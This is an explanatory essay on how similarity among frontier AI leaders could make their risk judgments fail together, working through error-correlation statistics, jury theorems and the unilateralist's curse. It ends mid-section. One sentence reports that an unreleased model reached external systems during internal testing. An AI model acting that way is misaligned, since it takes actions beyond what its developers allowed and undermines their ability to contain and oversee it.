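# Similarity among the people who steer frontier AI, and the risk that they misjudge together

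## What does it mean for AI leaders to misjudge together?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. There are few such companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the risk policies of eight developers: five American-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and three Chinese (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). A small number of executives, directors, investors and officials decide how such companies build, test, fund and release their systems. Here, a decision-maker is anyone with a formal or practical say in those choices.

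All AI leaders will sometimes misjudge a risk. The worry is that they will misjudge the same risk at the same time because they share a nationality, career path, board, investor or set of beliefs. The people in a position to stop a mistake would then also be the least likely to notice it. Much of what they have to get right concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to keep doing so in new situations.

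### Who decides

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the company's final internal decisions about risk, at Anthropic jointly with one other officer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or someone they designate makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. These rules may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

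The executives answer to boards. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and runs a Safety and Security Committee. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it can delay or block a release until safeguards are in place, but declined to say whether it ever has. Anthropic's board shares oversight with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors. The board and the trust normally learn of a risk decision after Anthropic's executives have made it. They must approve the decision only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose much of the risk.

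Investors seldom vote on a release, but they have influence because a company cannot train its next model without capital. Governments have blunter tools. In the United States, companies can volunteer their models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and describes an export-control directive of June 12, 2026 that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5.

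One person can hold two of these roles. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and senior adviser at CAISI, to its board. The Foundation said that in his government role he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

### Four judgments that keep coming back

The decision with the most immediate consequences is whether a model is safe to release. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to basing each "go/no-go" decision on whether the risk is acceptable, but someone still has to judge what is acceptable. People close to the work can doubt that judgment. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.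 Their alarm is evidence of opinion inside the companies, but it does not settle whether the models are too dangerous.

Release decisions rely on tests, so decision-makers must also judge what a test shows. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, most of which define dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may draw out more later. Under the same framework, a finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment". Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged in the same notice that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments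 "more subjective than we would like".

AI leaders also have to judge how fast capabilities will grow, because safeguards that would be ready in time at one pace would be late at a faster one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave faster progress since about the summer as one of his two reasons for slowing down. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy can depend on a forecast. The company counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to AI research, and if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. To apply that test, someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without the automation, which nobody can observe.

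The last dispute is over whether an AI developer could pause for long, or get rivals to join. The standard argument for doubt, which appears in Anthropic's policy, is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Short pauses do happen. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, eWeek reported. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

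### What counts as an error

An error is the difference between a judgment and the truth, so leaders can misjudge a question only if it has a correct answer. Jury theorems, the mathematical results on when a majority is likely to be right, rely on the same condition. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct alternative exists. The assumption is harmless for a question such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, because the answer doesn't depend on what the model's makers believe.

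Whether slowing down is possible is a more awkward case, because the leaders' beliefs can affect the answer. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) sets aside questions where the judges' opinions help to create the fact, such as whether there will be a bank run, since predicting one can cause it. Similarly, if each company believes its rivals will never slow down, each may keep going and make the belief true. One can avoid this circularity by asking whether companies would slow down if each could verify that all the others had. The answer does not depend on what the leaders currently expect, so they can all be wrong about it.

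Estimates of the overall danger from AI need similar care. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do, so AI development is unlike a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A forecast of catastrophe is therefore right or wrong only given some assumption about those choices.

### Thermometers from a bad batch

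Suppose somebody uses five thermometers from one factory batch to measure a room that is exactly 20 degrees, but the factory misprinted the batch's scale so that it reads two degrees too high. The readings are 21.8, 21.8, 22.0, 22.1 and 22.3. They agree closely, but their average is 22.0, and adding a hundred more thermometers from the batch would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. The two-degree error is a *shared bias*, an error in the same direction common to all members of a group, which averaging cannot remove. The differences of a few tenths of a degree between the thermometers are private errors, which tend to cancel. The misprinted scale is a *common cause*, something that influences several judgments at once. For people, it might be a teacher, an employer or a piece of evidence.

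Now suppose the buyer does not know which batch she has. Some batches read high and others low. One thermometer's error then helps to predict the errors of the rest, and *correlation* measures how closely the errors move together. Let B be the variance (the average squared size) of the errors that whole batches share, and P the variance of the private errors. The correlation between the errors of two thermometers from the same batch is

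B / (B + P).

With batch errors of typically 2 degrees and private errors of typically 0.2, that comes to 4 / 4.04, or about 0.99. If the private errors are also about 2 degrees, it falls to 0.5. At 0, one thermometer's error is no guide to another's; at 1, the whole batch makes the same error. (Correlations can also be negative, when errors tend to offset each other, but the cases that matter here lie between 0 and 1.)

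The formula describes many batches, and measuring how correlated people's errors are likewise requires many judgments, along with some way of finding out afterwards which were wrong. A single wrong decision shared by five companies is not enough to measure that correlation.

People's judgments are *independent* if, once the truth is known, one person's judgment doesn't help us guess another's. Before the truth is known, if one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, another probably does too, because both are responding to what the defendant did. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this link disappears once we know the defendant is guilty, because the first juror's opinion no longer helps us guess the second's. But if sunny weather makes all the jurors more forgiving, a link remains. Even when we know the defendant is guilty, one vote to acquit makes it more likely that the weather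 is sunny, and therefore that a second juror will also vote to acquit.

On their analysis, this kind of independence holds when no judge influences another and only the truth influences more than one of them. They think those conditions are quite special. Some correlation among AI leaders' errors is therefore to be expected, as it would be for any group of people who read the same research. The open questions are how strong the correlation is and whether it comes from what the leaders have in common.

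### Why agreement is poor evidence either way

People can agree because they are all right. If every frontier company concludes that some small, old model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and it cannot, they agree as competent companies would. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a contrasting example, in which a team of doctors gives a woman a pregnancy test and gets a rare false negative. Every doctor is wrong, even if they all reason perfectly well from the result, and consulting more doctors about the same result does not help. In both cases, an onlooker sees only that the experts agree. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the truth, which for frontier AI may become known only after the decision.

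Public disagreement between leaders offers little reassurance, because opponents may share a premise. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) quotes that sentence and argues instead for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Yet both start from similar estimates of how far China is behind. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing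 to China.

Nothing in their exchange suggests that the estimate is wrong. But if it were, both arguments would need revising at the same point, and a debate over whether to pause would be unlikely to reveal the error.

### Three claims, each of which can fail

The case for worrying about similar leaders depends on three claims: the decision-makers are alike, their similarity makes their errors correlated, and correlated errors make the joint outcome worse. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others.

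Whether the decision-makers are alike depends on what one compares. The similarity that matters for this argument is in whatever shapes the four judgments, and people who know one another may still think differently. In May 2026, the news site Semafor described a "tight-knit world of AI leaders", citing reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was an early investor in its rival Anthropic. But Semafor's other example was Elon Musk's failed lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he and Sam Altman had founded together.

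People can be alike without their errors being correlated. Being the same height does not make jurors wrong about the same defendants. A shared trait matters if it affects the judgment itself, as when common training teaches people to trust the same kind of test. Errors can also be correlated among people who are not alike. The doctors with the false negative could come from ten countries and ten medical schools, and the test would still mislead them. Or one person may lead and the rest follow, in which case, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note, the majority is no wiser than the leader. If frontier companies go wrong together for reasons like these, replacing their leaders with a more varied group might not help.

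The effect of shared misjudgment depends on how the separate judgments combine. When an executive's decision must get past a board and then a government, correlated errors do damage because each later check is meant to catch what the earlier ones missed. The OpenAI Foundation appealed to this idea when it welcomed Christiano as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Between companies, correlation can instead reduce the risk. If one unsafe release by any company is enough for a catastrophe, companies that err together create fewer separate chances of one than companies that err independently. The direction of the error matters too. If leaders all overrated the danger, they would all hold back useful systems, harming people who needed, for example, medicines that those systems might have helped to find.

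## How much accuracy does a group lose when its errors are correlated?

Suppose the heads of eight AI companies each estimate how many months remain until AI can automate most AI research, and an official averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, the average will usually be much closer to the truth than any one answer. If their errors are correlated, averaging helps less, and a short calculation shows how much less. Nobody pools AI leaders' judgments this neatly, but the same arithmetic applies whenever someone trusts a conclusion more because several of them share it.

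### The average of several estimates

Assume for now that each judge's errors average out to zero over many questions. Let s² be the variance of one judge's error and r the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of judges. With n judges there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². An average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is that total divided by n², which simplifies to

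s² [r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. The variance falls to s²/n if r is 0, but stays at s² if r is 1, however many judges there are.

The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges who would be as accurate together as the correlated group. The average of m independent judges has a variance of s²/m, so setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives

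n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this rises towards 1/r and never exceeds it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to the "design effect" that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. For eight judges it gives:

| Correlation r | Effective number of judges | Ceiling (1/r) | Typical error of the average, relative to one judge's |
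|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | none | 35% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 75% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between judges' errors reduces the accuracy of a group of eight by the equivalent of losing more than three judges. The benefit of adding judges also shrinks quickly. At a correlation of 0.3, the second judge adds the equivalent of about half an independent judge, and the eighth adds less than a tenth.

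Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors have any joint distribution, especially the normal (bell-curve) case. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". They also found that however many dependent sources a decision-maker consults, the information can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer.

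The formula assumes that every pair of judges has the same error correlation. This is a simplification, but Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds*, fitted a model of this kind to professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. When the correlation varies between pairs, one can add up the covariances directly. Suppose, for illustration, that five American companies' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as do three Chinese companies' errors, and that errors in one country are unrelated to errors in the other. The eight companies would be worth about three independent judges, compared with 1.8 if the correlation were 0.5 throughout.

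### A bias that averaging cannot remove

So far each judge's errors have averaged out to zero. The thermometers with the misprinted scale break that assumption, and so would AI leaders who all tended to expect progress too late. If every judge shares a bias of b, the average squared error of the group's estimate is

b² + s² [r + (1 − r)/n].

Suppose all eight executives tend to put the date six months too late, and their remaining errors are typically six months as well. One executive would typically miss by 8.5 months (the square root of the average squared error). Averaging all eight forecasts reduces this to 6.4 months if the remaining errors are independent, or 7.1 months if their correlation is 0.3. Adding more executives would never reduce it below the six months of error they all share.

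A correlation coefficient does not reflect a constant bias, because it measures how errors vary around their own averages. If eight executives' judgments are all six months late, plus or minus independent noise, their errors are uncorrelated and their effective number is eight, but their average judgment is still about six months late.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers a panel of twelve evaluators whose lasting personal biases have a correlation of 0.9, as might happen if all twelve had similar training. The panel reduces those biases only about as much as 1.1 independent members would, but its random variation from one occasion to the next falls to 0.29 of a single member's. Such a panel would give consistent verdicts that were almost as biased as one person's.

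Shared bias harms some decisions more than others. Arbuzov points out that when the same judges score every entry on a leaderboard, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the winner. Similarly, AI leaders who all underrated danger by the same amount could still rank their models correctly from safest to most dangerous. But they could release a model they should have held back, because a release decision compares a model's danger with a fixed threshold.

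### Page's identity

For a single question, there is an exact relation between a group's error and the spread of its estimates. The social scientist Scott Page popularised it in *The Difference* (2007):

crowd error = average error − diversity.

The crowd error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. The average error is the mean of the individual squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. The crowd error equals the average error minus diversity. Each judge's error before squaring is the error of the group's average plus the difference between the judge's estimate and that average. Squaring this sum and taking the mean over all judges gives the crowd error plus diversity, because the differences from the average sum to zero and the cross term vanishes.

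The five thermometers from the bad batch have an average error of 4.036 and a diversity of only 0.036. Subtracting the diversity from the average error leaves a crowd error of 4, the square of their two-degree bias.

It is tempting to conclude that a group should add diversity to reduce its error. The identity supports that only if the average error stays the same, or at least rises by less than the diversity does. Suppose the thermometer that read 22.3 breaks and reads 27.3 instead. Diversity jumps from 0.036 to about 4.6, but the average error jumps from about 4.0 to 13.6, and the crowd error more than doubles, to 9. Diversity here also means differences between estimates. People of different nationalities who give the same number contribute none, and twins who disagree contribute some. (Lu Hong and Page's theorem about diverse problem-solvers is a separate result.)

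The identity is consistent with the variance formula. If judges have no shared bias, then over many questions their average error is s² and their diversity is (1 − r)(1 − 1/n)s². Subtracting the diversity from the average error gives s²[r + (1 − r)/n] again. Correlation makes an average less accurate because people who err together give similar estimates, so less of their error cancels out.

### Majority votes

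Many judgments about AI are yes-or-no, such as whether a model is safe to release. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on such votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each judge has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Adding judges then makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

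Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. A majority is right if exactly three judges are right (which can happen in ten ways), if four are (five ways) or if all five are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

So the group is right 83.7% of the time, and 25 such judges would be right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the judges vote independently only half the time. The other half, all five copy a single judgment, which is right 70% of the time. The majority's accuracy is then halfway between 83.7% and 70%, or 76.8%, so copying halves the group's gain over a single judge. Adding judges helps only when they vote independently, so the majority cannot be right more than 85% of the time, however many join.

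### Why the same correlation can give different accuracies

In that copying model, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. Five other judges with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation may do better or worse as a group.

In another standard model, from Philip Boland and colleagues in 1989, each judge separately follows an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. The leader does not vote and is exactly as accurate as everyone else. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that the correlation between two judges' votes is then π². The reason is that two votes share a source only when both judges follow the leader. A correlation of 0.5 therefore requires each judge to follow the leader about 71% of the time. Working out both models for judges who are right 70% of the time gives:

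| | All five copy at once, half the time | Each follows a leader, 71% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five wrong | 15.1% | 9.5% |
| Three or four wrong | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| Majority right | 76.8% | 71.4% |
| Majority right in a very large group | 85% | 70% |

In a majority vote of five people, three wrong votes are enough to make the decision wrong, and two more make no difference. When everyone copies at once, many of the wrong votes fall in unanimous mistakes. If people instead each follow a leader separately, the same number of wrong votes is spread over more decisions, so the majority is wrong more often.

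Individual accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how likely each combination of votes is. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, credit this point to Serguei Kaniovski, who showed it in 2010 and therefore calculated the highest and lowest majority accuracy consistent with a given accuracy and correlation. By Braha and de Aguiar's account, Krishna Ladha's earlier paper, *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), derived conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which a majority is still more accurate than the average voter. Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups, where one group's mistakes tend to offset another's, can help the majority even when some voters are poorly informed.

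One condition of this sort follows from Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on how often a quantity can fall far below its average. If each judge is right with probability p, a very large group is sure to beat a single judge when

r < ((p − 0.5)/p)².

For judges who are right 70% of the time, the threshold is only about 0.08. This threshold is a guarantee for the worst case, so a group above it can still beat a single judge, as the judges who all copy at once do at a correlation of 0.5. But the opinion-leader model reaches the worst case. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a very large group in that model approaches perfect accuracy only if each judge follows the leader with a probability below 1 − 1/(2p). For these judges that probability is 0.29, which corresponds to the same correlation of 0.08. Just above it, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so thousands of judges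 are no more accurate than one.

### Influence through a network

People usually influence one another in many directions, and recent work has replaced the single leader with a network. In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025), voters repeatedly copy someone chosen at random, either another voter or a leader who never changes their mind. If two leaders back the right answer and one backs the wrong answer, each voter ends up right two-thirds of the time. The majority of a very large electorate does better, but by the model's formula it is still right only 75% of the time. With twenty leaders against ten and an electorate of the same size, each voter is still right two-thirds of the time, but the majority's accuracy rises to about 97% because opinions come from thirty fixed sources instead of three.

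The 2026 paper adds different network shapes and voters who sometimes adopt the opposite of the view they encounter. In simulations with 501 voters, networks dominated by a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks with about the same number of connections. Ring-shaped networks, where people listen only to their near neighbours, did better than random ones. On every network, the majority was less accurate than it would have been if voters had listened only to the committed leaders.

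Habitual contrarians did not restore the group's accuracy. If voters go against the views they encounter at any fixed rate below half the time, the majority vote of a very large group becomes no more accurate than a coin toss, because the contrarians outweigh the few leaders.

These voters have no evidence of their own and never exchange reasons, so the models describe herding but leave out what people learn by arguing. The results for very large electorates also provide little direct evidence about a handful of executives. The simulations are more useful as a warning that a person whom many others consult can make their errors more alike, even if few of them consult one another.

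### When everyone sees the same evidence

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) added shared evidence, like the doctors' misleading pregnancy test, to Condorcet's framework and reached a much less optimistic conclusion than Condorcet did.

In their model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Jurors see only the evidence, so the truth can influence them only through it. For any given body of evidence, their votes are independent, because anything else that affects a vote is particular to that juror. But when the evidence can vary, the votes are correlated. If ten jurors wrongly acquit, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh is likely to acquit too.

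Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could without knowing the truth. They define a juror's competence as the chance of agreeing with that observer, and assume that this chance is above one half whatever the evidence. A juror who agrees with the ideal observer can still be wrong. For example, both might convict an innocent person who has no alibi and whose hair was blown to the crime scene by the wind.

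Let q be the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and M the chance that most jurors agree with the ideal observer. The majority can reach the truth by reading good evidence correctly, or by luckily misreading misleading evidence. Its accuracy is therefore

qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

(Dietrich and List let q differ between guilty and innocent defendants, which doesn't affect the argument.) As the jury grows, M approaches 1 by Condorcet's theorem, so the jury's accuracy approaches q but never exceeds it. If the evidence is sound 90% of the time, the limit is 90%. If each juror also reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time, a single juror is right 66% of the time, five are right 77% of the time and 25 are right 89% of the time.

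The correlation between two of these jurors is only about 0.06. Someone who measured it might reasonably conclude that the jurors were nearly independent and miss the ceiling on the group's accuracy. The correlation is low because jurors who often misread the evidence make many private mistakes in addition to the error they share.

The ceiling also limits how much an observer can learn from unanimity. Suppose guilt and innocence seemed equally likely before the trial, and the evidence is again sound 90% of the time. After a unanimous guilty verdict from an enormous jury, the probability of guilt is still only 90%. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95%, no jury can establish guilt. Dietrich and List remark that even ten million agreeing jurors would not be enough. By the same reasoning, if every frontier AI company judged a model safe from one shared set of test results, their agreement would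 not justify more confidence than the tests alone.

The group needs new evidence to raise the ceiling. Dietrich and List contrast the courtroom with a case in which each juror examines the crime scene from a different perspective and finds a separate clue. Condorcet's theorem can hold in that case if the clues are independent and each new juror finds a new one. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a similar example, in which each doctor runs a separate test for a virus, but they doubt that evidence is ever fully independent in this way.

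### Independence and competence pull apart

Condorcet's theorem requires judges to be independent and more often right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that one can almost never justify both assumptions at once. To make the votes independent, one has to hold fixed everything that affects several judges, including their evidence, their methods and even the heat in the room. But in some situations the fixed evidence misleads nearly everyone, and the judges are more often wrong than right. Across all situations, the judges may well be right more often than wrong, but the common causes vary from case to case and make their votes correlated.

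On a problem that misleads most judges, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of five independent judges has a 30% chance of being right, the majority has a 16% chance. With 25 such judges, it has about a 2% chance.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to assume only that judges *tend* to be competent. For instance, problems on which they are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 30% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of percentages that adds up to 100. Larger groups are then still more accurate on average across all problems, but their accuracy levels off at the chance that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side. This offers limited reassurance about AI. Whether current methods can keep a much more capable system aligned is one particular problem,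 and good average performance on other problems doesn't show whether the circumstances favour the truth on this one.

Reducing correlation can also make a group less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that people who deliberate share evidence, which makes their judgments more alike but ideally makes each of them more competent. Five judges who always agree and are right 90% of the time are more accurate than five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, because a majority of the independent judges is right only 83.7% of the time.

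In the copying example, the five part-time copilers, who are each right 70% of the time, do only as well as a group as five fully independent judges who are each right about 65% of the time. Full independence therefore makes up for about five percentage points of individual accuracy. Replacing the copiers with independent outsiders would make the group less accurate if the outsiders were each right much less than 65% of the time. Adding weaker judges can also lower accuracy. If a judge who is right 90% of the time is joined by two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

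### Correlations measured in real panels

Delft University of Technology has collected expert-judgment studies in which experts answer test questions with known answers alongside the questions of real interest. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, recorded whether each expert's middle estimate in these studies was above or below the true value, then calculated how often pairs of experts erred on the same side.

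In a panel of eight experts on how released material disperses, part of a joint American and European study, the average correlation was about 0.55. Individual pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. All eight experts erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 test questions, whereas independent experts with the same individual tendencies would have done so on fewer than one. For five investment managers estimating Dutch office rents, the average correlation was 0.32. If the correlations between the sizes of the errors were similar, the eight dispersion experts would be worth about 1.7 independent judges and the five managers about 2.2. (Nine AI models acting as judges were worth 2.18 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).)

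The dispersion experts also seem to have shared a bias. Each guessed too low on more than half of the questions, and the highest share was 83%. The correlation of 0.55 doesn't include this shared bias, so the effective number understates how much they had in common.

Those two panels were illustrations, and dependence was less evident across the whole collection. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in about half of the panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. However, the panels that failed to show dependence tended to have few test questions, which makes even a strong correlation hard to detect. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, later analysed every study in the Delft database. Where experts' judgments were correlated, statistical models that allowed for the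 correlation produced better forecasts than models that ignored it.

The panels show that specialists' judgments can be far from independent even on technical questions with definite answers. But none of these figures applies to AI executives, who face different questions and seldom find out quickly whether they were right.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) uses a mathematical model to explain the correlation between judges by five factors, including how reliable the judges are and how much weight they give each cue, or piece of information. The correlation among the cues themselves turned out to be central. When two cues tend to point the same way, experts who rely on different ones can still reach similar conclusions. AI executives who trust different safety tests could therefore make the same mistake if the tests tend to fail together.

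## When does similarity make disaster less likely?

If one company's mistake is enough to cause a disaster, disaster can be less likely when companies tend to err together than when they err independently. Correlated errors usually make an average or a majority vote less accurate, but that doesn't settle the question here because AI companies don't vote on one another's releases.

### How many mistakes it takes

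Take the five judges who are each wrong 30% of the time, and suppose again that they either judge independently or all copy a single judgment half the time. The effect of copying depends on how many of them must be wrong for disaster to follow:

| Disaster follows if | Independent judges | Copying half the time |
|---|---|---|
| at least one judge errs | 83% | 57% |
| a majority errs | 16% | 23% |
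| all five err | 0.24% | 15% |

Whether or not the judges copy, an average of one and a half of the five are wrong in each round, but copying bunches the mistakes into fewer rounds. This makes disaster less likely if a single mistake is fatal, because more rounds pass without any mistake, but more likely if one sound judgment is enough to save everyone.

Copying half the time moves each figure in the table halfway towards 30%, one judge's chance of being wrong. In this model, similarity reduces the risk whenever an independent group would fail more often than one judge would.

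If five judges each err 1% of the time, having them all copy the same judge half the time cuts the chance of at least one error from 4.9% to about 3%. But it raises the chance that all five err from one in ten billion to one in 200. The drop is about two percentage points and the rise is half a point, but the rise is far larger as a ratio.

### Companies side by side, and checks in a row

Release decisions across companies resemble the first row of the table if one reckless release is enough for catastrophe. Before one company releases a dangerous model, an executive, a board and a government may all have to wrongly approve it. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared these two structures in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two reviewers approves it. In a "hierarchy", both must approve. If each reviewer independently approves a project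 with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) in the polyarchy and p² in the hierarchy.

Suppose each reviewer approves 30% of bad projects and 70% of good ones:

| | Bad projects approved | Good projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can approve | 51% | 91% |
| Both must approve | 9% | 49% |
| The reviewers always agree | 30% | 70% |

Sah and Stiglitz found that polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones. When reviewers always agree, both structures produce the same results, as the last row shows, so agreement makes a polyarchy more cautious and a hierarchy less so. If reckless releases are the main danger, someone who thinks differently from other AI leaders would do more good on a board that can block a release than leading another company.

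Some protections fail only if everyone errs. If five companies study the same training method and any of them would publish a serious flaw, the flaw stays hidden only when all five miss it. A company working on a different method can also give the others an alternative if the common one proves unsafe. Layering technical protections likewise helps only if they don't all fail under the same conditions, so *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail.

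### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but until then there were virtually none in the wild. The rabbits multiplied rapidly and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper 2013, journal article 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the step will happen too often, even if they all care only about the common good. This is because the person with the highest estimate of the step's value decides the outcome, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

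In their model, each of N people estimates the value of the step with an independent error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the step is actually harmful, and p is the chance that one person mistakes it for a good one. The chance that at least one person acts is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

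Similarity weakens the curse. If the five people's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them acts would fall from 58% to 41%. But people whose random errors are correlated may also share a bias. If all five also overrated the step by 1 on average, the chance would rise to 83%. Similar AI leaders would therefore be safer than varied ones only if they were not also more optimistic.

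Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence and reasoning. If that is impractical, each could ask what the step would be worth if their own estimate were the highest in the group, and act only if their estimate exceeds a stricter threshold. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0.54 for two people to 1 for four. People could also keep their own opinions but defer to a law, a majority vote or a member chosen by an arbitrary rule, such as the tallest.

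A majority vote cuts the five people's chance of acting wrongly from 58% to 3%, because three of them must be mistaken instead of one. But under this rule, correlation makes a wrong action more likely. With a correlation of 0.5, the majority acts wrongly 11% of the time, which is still much better than letting anyone act alone. So a group that adopts voting to escape the curse gains most if its members think independently.

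The curse also arises when any one person can block a step. For example, one company could block a joint slowdown of AI development if every leading company had to take part. Competitors also face legal limits on such agreements. Suppose the danger is real, and each of five companies recognises it 70% of the time. If they judged independently, all five would agree to slow down only 17% of the time. If they shared one judgment half the time and judged independently otherwise, they would all agree 43% of the time. If four companies were enough, the figures would be 53% and 61%. Similar leaders would also find it easier to act together when they were wrong. If the danger were imaginary and each company mistakenly saw it 30% of the time, all five would slow down needlessly 15% of the time with the same partial sharing, compared with 0.24% if they judged independently.

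Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good and disagrees only about how to achieve it. Rivalry can add to the danger. Suppose a company thinks its own launch would carry a 20% risk of ruin, but that otherwise its rival will launch with a 30% risk. Launching first then seems to make the world safer, and the worse ruin would be, the stronger the reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result for a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Similarity does not help here. If all the leaders think they are the most careful, each has a reason to rush, though at most one of them can be right.

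### Objections to conformity

The curse depends on people acting on their own impressions without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers what happens if they do ask. Suppose five scientists are considering whether to publish a risky paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist's impression is right 70% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression should notice that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are silent because they all had unfavourable impressions, the paper has only a 7% chance of being good.

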